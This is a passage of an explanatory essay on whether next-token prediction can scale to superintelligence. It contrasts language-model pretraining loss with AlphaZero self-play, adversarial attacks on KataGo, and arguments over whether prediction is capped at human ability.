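# Whether text prediction can scale to superintelligence, and how it differs from training a program to win at Go

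## Two ways of training, and the question between them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of a text. The strongest programs for the board game Go learned by playing against themselves and adjusting to who won, and they became better than every human player. Both kinds of system use a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers little by little to improve a score. A Go program's score depends on winning, even if it wins with moves no human would have played, while a language model's score depends on how well it predicts what people wrote. The question is whether prediction alone, given enough text and computing power, could lead to superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual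 work, or whether a predictor remains limited by the abilities of the people who wrote its training text.

### Tokens, prediction loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the typical English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token, while "flugelhorn" is split into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn".

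The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. The model in this example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

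Training uses the same probabilities to grade the model. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes minus the logarithm of it, and averages over all the tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens and L is the prediction loss, also called cross-entropy or pretraining loss. A lower loss is better. A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a token it gave probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and a token it gave probability 1/1000 adds 6.9.

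Suppose the text continues with "all the fish". The 0.44 below is Jurafsky and Martin's figure, and the other two probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Token that came next | Probability from the model | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| fish | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Average (prediction loss) | | 0.81 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^0.81, or about 2.25. A model that always narrowed the next token down to k equally likely candidates would have a loss of ln k, and so a perplexity of k. A perplexity of 2.25 therefore means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. Each measure can be calculated from the other, and people in the field switch between them freely.

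Optimisation pressure is how much the training score improves when a system gets slightly better at a given skill. In the example, suppose the model learns that "So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish" is the title of a novel by Douglas Adams, and its probability for "fish" rises from 0.25 to 0.50. The loss over these three tokens drops from 0.81 to 0.58. In a text of a million tokens where the phrase occurs once, the same gain lowers the average loss by less than 0.000001. The pressure is therefore much stronger for spelling, which matters on almost every line, than for a skill that matters once in a million tokens, however difficult or valuable that skill may be.

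The first and longest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model only predicts text, most of it from the web. This stage produces a base model. Jurafsky and Martin explain that after each prediction, the training program discards the model's guess and supplies the true token before the model predicts the next one. A model in pretraining therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes, which matters for the comparison with Go.

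After pretraining, developers usually train the model to predict good responses to instructions. This is still text prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully selected body of text. They then train the model with reinforcement learning.

### Go, reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for the result (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Training requires no examples of the right action, only a way to judge the result, so the choice of reward is decisive. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, describes that choice as "fiendishly tricky" for a general-purpose system such as a language model.

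In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. The rules fit on a page, and a computer can easily determine who won. A program can also learn through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which it plays against a copy of itself. The opponent improves as the program does, so the games stay at the right level of difficulty.

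DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this method for AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games. A member of the team recalled in a profile published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the program went from "completely random behavior all the way to superintelligent behavior". This use of "superintelligent" is looser than the definition above, because AlphaGo Zero was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else.

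It lacked general ability, meaning skill that carries over to tasks unlike the ones a system trained on. *tufazip* (He, 2026), a report on compressing Wikipedia with a neural network, compares two of the best-known definitions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its ability to reach its goals across many different environments. François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills from what one already knows. A model trained on nearly everything written might do well in many settings because its training text included something similar to each, and it would then rate higher under Legg and Hutter's definition than under Chollet's. Skill that carries over to unfamiliar tasks is closer to Chollet's definition, and it is harder to show in a language model because it is difficult to be sure what the training text left out.

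### Two differences at once

A Go program is trained to win one game, while a language model is trained to predict text of every kind that people write. The two differ in both objective and breadth of domain, so comparing them doesn't isolate the difference between winning and predicting. Systems exist for all four combinations of objective and breadth.

| | One game | Everything people write |
|---|---|---|
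| Predicting | A network that predicts the next move in experts' games of Go or chess | A base model |
| Winning, or scoring well | AlphaZero | A language model that developers reward across many tasks |

The original AlphaGo began in the top left cell. Its first networks learned to predict the next move in a collection of expert games. *Planning in LLMs*, an essay comparing AlphaGo with language models, points out that this is the same kind of target as next-token prediction. The networks assign a probability to each possible next move, as a language model does to each possible next token. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, mastered chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, but it belongs in the one-game column because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

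Most informal arguments compare the top right cell with the bottom left, which changes both the objective and the domain. Self-play produced superhuman Go, while prediction produced chatbots that for years made elementary mistakes. Prediction may be the weaker objective, as some people conclude, but Go is also a far smaller domain, with perfect information and an unambiguous winner, and a predictor might do very well there too. Similarly, the breadth of the text could fully explain why a base model can translate, summarise and write code while AlphaZero can only play games, a difference that some people credit to prediction.

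A fair comparison changes either the objective or the range of material and holds the other fixed. The left column shows the effect of the objective, because it compares predicting with winning in the same game. Along the top row, the objective is always prediction and only the range of material grows, so differences there show the effect of breadth.

The right column is harder to use in this way because its lower cell is not a pure case. AlphaZero started from random play, but developers build the rewarded language model from a base model that has already been through all of pretraining. The rewarded model's domain is also not quite "everything", because reinforcement learning needs tasks with a score attached, and people have to construct them. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has thousands of these training environments, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*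 (2026). They cover far more than one game but much less than the written record.

### Where the debate came from

The idea that text prediction could scale to superintelligence gained support with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and was trained only to predict the next token of internet text. Yet after a few examples in its prompt, it could do some arithmetic, translate, or unscramble anagrams without having been trained specifically for any of these tasks.

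In *The scaling hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) took these results as support for a view that few researchers then held. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. For text, the argument is that human writing relies throughout on logic, causality and knowledge of the world, so once a model has learned the easy regularities, such as spelling and grammar, it can lower its loss further only by learning the difficult ones.

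*The Scaling Hypothesis* is more candid about the weak points of this argument than many of its later admirers have been. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning anything deeper. Branwen called the argument "logically impeccable" but said it had never been convincing because it felt "too much like a magic trick". Evidence that the method worked in practice, and with a modest amount of computation, changed Branwen's mind. GPT-3 took only about twice the computation that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero.

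Part of that evidence was a scaling law. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), loss typically falls as a power of the resources used in training, L(C) = αC^(−β), where C might be the amount of computation and L is, strictly, the part of the loss that training can still remove. The exponent is small. With the value Branwen used, 0.048, a thousand times the computation of GPT-3 would lower the loss from about 1.73 to about 1.24. Such curves let a laboratory forecast a model's loss before training it, but not the abilities that come with that loss. Branwen asked what a further drop of this size would bring and answered "I don't know", and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still describes the step from loss to performance on tasks as "far more complex". The 2020 evidence therefore strongly supported the claim that more computation improves prediction. The further claim that better prediction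 leads to superintelligence rested mostly on the argument Branwen had found suspicious.

Some people explicitly made the further claim that, in the limit, a perfect predictor can predict everything. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), an essay looking back on the dispute, describes their reasoning. They argued that a model has to learn arithmetic to predict what follows "5 + 4 =", and that one could likewise type "The solution to alignment is:" into a perfect predictor and read off a good answer. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

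Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the common reply that such a system is "just a next-token predictor" confuses what shaped the system with how it works inside. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet people doing a sum are still doing arithmetic. This seems right, and it removes one bad argument against prediction. But it doesn't show that the pressure to predict text is enough to produce every ability one might want, which is still in dispute.

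Meanwhile the laboratories stopped relying on prediction alone. A base model continues a text, whether or not that helps the user, and The New Atlantis describes how base models could drift into the tone of an internet commenter. For ChatGPT, released in 2022, OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of responses, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and OpenAI trained the language model to produce responses that this network scored higher. Developers have since begun to reward correct answers as well as pleasing ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills taught by reinforcement learning. Branwen speculated in 2020 about a large predictor serving as the backbone of an agent that learns from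 reward on thousands of tasks, and in 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" to the passage.

How much each stage contributes to the result is disputed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The two scores fit both views equally well, since rewards may have either drawn out abilities that GPT-4o already had in latent form or built abilities that prediction had not supplied.

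## How self-play takes a Go program past human players

A language model's training text contains the right answer at every token, but a program that learns Go from its own games has no such answers to learn from. Its first moves are random, and the only feedback is a win or a loss after a few hundred moves, most of which may have had little to do with the result. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, addresses this with a search that looks ahead and improves on the neural network's guesses. Training then adjusts the network to predict the improved guesses. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) restated the algorithm two months later in a more general form, AlphaZero, and this section uses its notation.

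### The network's guesses and the search

The network's input is a board position, given only as black and white stones, without the handmade features that earlier versions of AlphaGo relied on (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). The network has two outputs, both meaningless before training. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities for the next move, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win) that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. If there are no draws, v = 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning.

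No computer could check every continuation. Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with current tools, gives the rough numbers in an interview, Dwarkesh's *Eric Jang*. With up to 361 options at each of about 300 moves, there are far more continuations than atoms in the universe. The program therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only a small number of promising lines. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play, at every step taking the move a with the highest score:

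Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a from this position, N is the total for all moves, Q(a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached, and c is a constant. At first the right-hand term dominates, so simulations go to the moves that the network rates as likely. As a move gets more visits, that term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q(a). When a simulation reaches a new position, the program runs the network on it once and includes the resulting v in the average for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

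After the simulations (800 per move in AlphaZero's training), the program turns the visit counts into new move probabilities, π. Suppose a position has three plausible moves. Move A captures two stones at once but loses a larger group a few moves later, and the network's initial probabilities don't account for that loss.

| Move | Network's probability p | Visits in the search | Search probability π |
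|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 |

The early simulations mostly explore A. Once they reach the lost group, A's average value falls and later simulations go to B. The search makes this correction without outside advice by combining the network's estimates of many later positions. Later positions are often easier to judge, because a capture that was only threatened before has now happened. Silver and colleagues add that the network's errors tend to cancel out in the average, whereas the search in traditional chess programs passes the largest error up to the final decision.

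### What the network learns to predict

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of each training game, drawing its moves according to π, with some random noise so that it also tries moves it would otherwise ignore. At the end the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program stores every position together with its π and z, and training changes the network's weights θ (its adjustable numbers) to reduce this loss:

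l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave v = 0.1 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.1)² = 1.21. The middle term is the same cross-entropy that language-model training minimises, except that the target is a list of probabilities instead of a single correct token. In the example above, it is 1.09 for the network's original guess and would fall to 0.75, the lowest possible value, if p matched π exactly. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, with its own constant c, that makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

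The network in a self-play program is itself a predictor. Silver and Hassabis describe training it "to predict moves, as well as the eventual winner". It differs from a network that learns to predict human moves in where its targets come from. A collection of human games stays as good as the people who played them. In self-play, a search starts from the network's own guesses, p, and produces a target, π, that is usually better than p. Training moves p toward π, so the next search starts from better guesses and returns a better π.

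Self-play is not mathematically guaranteed to improve the program at every step. To guard against getting worse, AlphaGo Zero used a newly trained network to generate games only if it won 55% of its test games against the best earlier network. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually, and it still improved.

Dwarkesh's introduction to the Jang interview explains why this kind of feedback is so efficient. When a developer rewards a language model for a correct final answer, training has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens contributed to it. Tree search instead suggests a move at every turn that the introduction calls "strictly better". That is too strong, because a search that relies on the network's v can inherit the network's mistakes, but a correction at every move is still far more informative than one result per game.

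The result z is still essential. The search depends on v, and p learns from the search, so without z they could become consistent with each other but wrong about the game. Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, stresses this in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He says that a system has to find out for itself whether something helped, without relying on a third party to say what is right, and that imitating people would not take it beyond human performance.

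### Why the pressure to improve lasts

The network learns from z, the result of each game, which positions lead to wins. The search then favours moves towards those positions, and p, the network's move probabilities, is trained to match the search. This trains the network to win, even though the loss has no term that rewards winning directly. Any skill that changes who wins therefore affects training, whether or not a human player has ever had it.

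A small gain in strength raises a Go program's win rate most when its opponent is equally strong. Under the standard Elo formula, which converts rating differences into chances of winning, the increase is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the program's current chance of winning. Against an equal opponent, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a program that already wins 99% of its games, it is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the same gain has about one twenty-fifth of the effect. A program that practised against a fixed opponent would soon win nearly every game, and further gains would barely change its win rate. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the program, so the win rate stays near 50% and small gains keep having a large effect, from beginner to superhuman level.

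An opponent that is much too strong is also unhelpful. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran into this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* when they trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. A network with random weights loses almost every game against KataGo, so they started with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as their program's win rate rose, a schedule that self-play doesn't need.

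Self-play can improve a Go program only until it plays perfectly. Go is a finite game with no hidden information or chance, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but those proofs do not cover a real network trained on a limited number of games.

Nobody knows how close the best Go programs are to perfect play on the full board, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Results from smaller games suggest caution about assuming they are close. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a comparison of the top programs for Awari, a board game with seeds and pits, against a database of perfect play. People had assumed that these programs were almost perfect, but the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. For Go on a 9 by 9 board,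 the *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines rated as draws have kept that rating from one edition to the next, while the ratings of inferior moves have mostly moved closer to a certain win or loss. Some ratings still changed a lot, so the program seems to be approaching perfect play on the small board without having reached it.

### What self-play needs

Go suits this method unusually well because its rules can be programmed exactly. The search uses those rules to generate each position it considers, recognise the end of a game and score the result, so any error in them would train the program to play a different version of the game.

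Each simulation also has to take little time and computation. AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go. At 800 simulations a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, that is more than three trillion simulations, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Nobody could run three trillion chemistry experiments or ask people to judge three trillion essays. Jang credits a later program, KataGo, with a 40-fold reduction in the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch, and estimates that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars.

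Finally, self-play needs a clear result, and even Go needed a change in how games are scored. Human players end a game by agreeing on which stones are dead, and they play on if they disagree. Jang explains that Go programs train under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which settle any final position by counting and sometimes award points that a human would regard as lost. Most intellectual work, such as writing a history of the French Revolution, has no equivalent of those rules, though a proof that a computer can check comes close.

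### Results in Go

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a summary of the 2017 *Nature* paper of the same title, describes how AlphaGo Zero improved. After three hours, it played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours, it had learned to account for territory and which groups of stones would survive, and after 70 hours its play was balanced and high-level. After three days and millions of games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 40 days, it had also overtaken AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the version that played Lee used 48.

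The Elo ratings in that summary are 3,144 for the version that beat the European champion in 2015, 3,739 for the one that beat Lee and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so AlphaGo Zero's odds against the version that beat Lee are about 4,000 to one. *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans. However, these ratings rest largely on games between programs and are hard to picture at such extremes.

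Handicap games are a more concrete measure. Silver recalled in the Lex Fridman interview that in 2000 a nine-year-old gave the strongest Go program nine free moves and still won. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo, lost the first game and won the other two. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin began the deciding game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning, and he had five hours while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that by winning the second game, Shin became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

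The program could still win almost every even game. But the match suggests that even at odds of thousands to one, the difference in quality of play can be fairly small, and that the best human can make it up with plenty of time and an extra stone or two. Professionals use KataGo to analyse their games, so the human standard has probably risen since 2017.

### One algorithm, three networks

DeepMind used AlphaZero to test whether the method depended on Go. Chess and shogi look less suited to the method because their pieces move in different ways, a queen can cross the board in one move, and games can end in draws. DeepMind kept the algorithm, the network design and nearly all the settings the same, and started each network from random weights. AlphaZero played the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days in Go. The programs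 had one minute per move.

| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times were short because an enormous amount of computation ran in parallel. AlphaZero beat Stockfish even though it examined far fewer chess positions, about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero had independently discovered, and often played, each of the 12 openings most common in human chess. This suggests that some human knowledge of chess reflects the game itself and that a learner can recover it from the rules alone.

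*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong". This is true of the algorithm, but DeepMind used it to train a separate, specialized network for each game. The Go network chooses among 362 moves, the chess network among 4,672 and the shogi network among 11,259. Their inputs also differ, with special entries for castling in chess and captured pieces in shogi. The chess network cannot express a Go move, and AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess contributed nothing to its shogi.

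### The attacks on KataGo

A program's superhuman record against strong opponents doesn't show how it plays against unusual ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by training attacking programs against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During its own search, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

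The researchers' first successful attack exploited the scoring rules. It tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under Tromp–Taylor counting, even though a human would have considered the attacker's scattered stones dead. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

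With that rule in place, Wang and colleagues trained another attacker, using 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and found a deeper weakness. KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, the attacker surrounds the ring, and KataGo fails to save the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. The attack won 72% when KataGo used ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. More search helps KataGo, but the search relies on the same faulty evaluations.

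The attacker is otherwise terrible at Go, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The trick worked even when the researcher gave the bot nine free stones, a head start that would practically guarantee a win for a human professional. Other players have used the same trick to beat several other superhuman Go programs.

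KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attack soon stopped working, but the attacker trained further and won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new exploit and KataGo learned to resist it. They also trained a Go program from scratch with a different network design, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's design was to blame. Finally, they attacked newer official versions of KataGo, whose training included more and more cyclic positions.

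| Program under attack | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
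| Program with a vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't make the recapture it needs because a rule forbids repeating positions. The attack exploited a new kind of mistake, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, shows a similar effect for the new cyclic attack on the December 2023 version. The attack's win rate dropped from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. The repairs therefore made attacks harder and more computationally demanding but didn't remove the vulnerability.

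A later design, *ResTNet* (2024), mixes transformer layers into the usual Go network so that it can take in more of the board at once. This considerably lowered the cyclic attack's success rate, which had averaged about 70%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. It was tested on known cyclic positions, which are easier to defend against than new attacks. In their own experiments, Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo repeatedly learned to resist a known attack and then lost to newly trained attackers.

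Since the transformer did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges, and neither copy loses because of a mistake they both make. Self-play puts strong pressure on the program to win, but this corrects only mistakes that some opponent in training punishes. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but would take more computation.

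This is probably not the whole explanation. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played 18% of its training games against an opponent that exploited this mistake, and it still learned to handle little more than the versions it had met. The rings all look much alike to a human player, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. So part of the failure seems to come from how neural networks generalise from examples, and there is no obvious reason a network trained on text would avoid it.

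## What the prediction loss rewards, and whether it stops at human level

A Go program in self-play always faces an opponent about as strong as itself, so training keeps rewarding improvement long after the program has passed every human player. A language model has no such opponent and learns from text that people have already written. But the formula for the prediction loss gives no reason to think that training stops improving a model once it is as capable as those writers.

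### The entropy floor and the gap

Suppose that after some opening text, the true probability that token x comes next is p(x), and the model's probability is q(x). Weighting each token's loss by how often that token really follows gives the model's average loss at this point:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Since −ln q(x) equals −ln p(x) + ln(p(x)/q(x)), the loss splits into two sums:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

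H(p) is the entropy floor, the lowest loss possible on this kind of text. It depends only on what the preceding text leaves undetermined, so no change to the model affects it. Training can therefore lower the loss only by reducing KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution q is from the true distribution p. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, because ln z ≤ z − 1 and therefore Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 0.

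*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, describes a medical report on a patient who becomes confused and develops tremors. The report continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be", and the model gives "elevated" a probability of 0.7, "normal" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. Suppose that reports with exactly this opening continue with "elevated" 50% of the time, "normal" 40% and something else 10% (these figures are invented). Counting "something else" as a single outcome, the model's average loss is 1.05, made up of a floor of 0.94 and a gap of 0.11 that training can remove. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.94, because the opening doesn't settle what the laboratory found.

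Human ability does not appear in the formula. A doctor filling in the same blank would also assign probabilities and have a gap. The loss can keep falling after the model's gap shrinks to the size of the doctor's, until the model matches the true probabilities. Nobody knows those probabilities for ordinary text, so a laboratory can measure a model's total loss but not how much of it is floor and how much is gap.

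The floor also doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to predict the next token. If the earlier text fully determines that token, the entropy is zero, even if working it out would take a computer a million years. A model that can't work it out has a loss well above the floor, which training could in principle still reduce.

### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used cases like this to argue against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. The internet probably has a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Anyone can write the line "8051, 83, 97" by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8051 first, so it has to factor 8051 to predict 83. It can then find 97 by division. If the primes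 are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still write such a line almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let existing machines find the factors in a reasonable time.

The same is true of a list of hashes, each followed by its original text. A hash function scrambles a text into a short string. It is easy to compute and, if the function is good, practically impossible to reverse. To predict the text from its hash, the predictor has to reverse the function, which is much harder than running it as the writer did.

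Most of the post's other examples are more ordinary. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found, and a model has to predict it from the text before it. If people could do that reliably, they wouldn't have needed the experiment. News stories report events that perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of them. People also spend hours or days on a text that the model has to predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token.

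AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* adds a case in which the writers don't understand their own subject. Doctors record the histories of patients with a new disease. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes both down. A weak model might predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To predict many such records accurately, a model would eventually need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had. Cleo Nardo's post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives another example, from chess. The internet contains games between copies of Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, and a model would predict their moves better if it could play at Stockfish's level, even though people uploaded the games.

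These examples don't all support the argument equally well. A product of two primes determines its factors, so all the loss on the factors is gap. The ammonia report has a substantial floor, but medical knowledge can still close the gap above it. Yudkowsky's last example is a person who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that has read everything this person posted and can give "mongo" a probability of 20%. But if the choice of "mongo" depended on a passing brain state that left no trace in the text, most of the loss on that word is floor, which greater intelligence can't reduce.

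The sound examples imply that a model that already predicts as well as a person, or already has the abilities of the people who wrote the text, could still lower its loss by becoming more capable. How much a particular skill would lower the loss depends on how often the skill matters in the text. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, gave an extreme case. If a text listed the outputs of logical circuits before the inputs that produced them, a perfect predictor could solve any puzzle whose answers are easy to check. Shlomi didn't expect a real model to manage this, but the obstacle would be the network and its training rather than the loss.

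### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, agreed in the comments that predicting the internet's next token is not capped at human intelligence, but rejected Yudkowsky's claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that a language model's training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit replied that human brains also try to minimise prediction error, on input from the senses, and that this task has no upper limit either. Kulveit gave the example of a friend who analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required predicting the combined results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes people as predictors of the next "sense-datum".

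How hard a task is depends on the standard of performance. Predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to live as a typical person is clearly easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but the first standard is ordinary and the second is near-perfect. When both standards are realistic, neither task is clearly easier, because GPT-4 would fail at the human task and a human could not match GPT-4's prediction loss.

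Yudkowsky answered that the post was a reply to one specific argument, that models only imitate human text and so have no use for abilities humans lack. He said he had claimed only that being human is not enough to do the model's task. A later review in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called this a motte-and-bailey, a retreat from a bold claim to one that is easy to defend. Another commenter read the disputed sentence as saying that the task leaves room to do better than a human, and added that this is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that reading. Kulveit seems right about the original wording, but the corrected version is enough to argue against a human ceiling. It is also a modest claim, since a task can leave room for superhuman performance without anyone achieving it.

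Kulveit's other point matters more for what real models will learn. People and language models both have limited resources, so both put their effort where it reduces error most efficiently. Some people would love to predict winning lottery numbers, but that isn't evidence that they can. A mind with limited computing power would be foolish to use much of it to predict made-up words. Kulveit also suggests that the simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that caused them, which would make the model think more like a human, at least in that respect.

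Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used a version of rock paper scissors to illustrate the weakness of arguments based on a task's difficulty. Each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of its games is not impressive, because random choices would do as well. Christiano did expect language models to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But a model's achievements depend on the loss it reaches, and GPT-4 was far from the lowest possible loss.

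The argument so far establishes that the loss has no ceiling at human ability. Whether training will take an actual model past human level depends on the network, the data and the amount of computation, and the answer may differ between skills. Even a model that predicted text better than people would not necessarily be a superintelligence. AGI Friday argues only that there is "no clear ceiling", and If Anyone Builds It concedes that its case doesn't show that language models will ever be able to automate science. Researchers have, however, directly compared models with people at prediction itself.

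### People and models in the same prediction game

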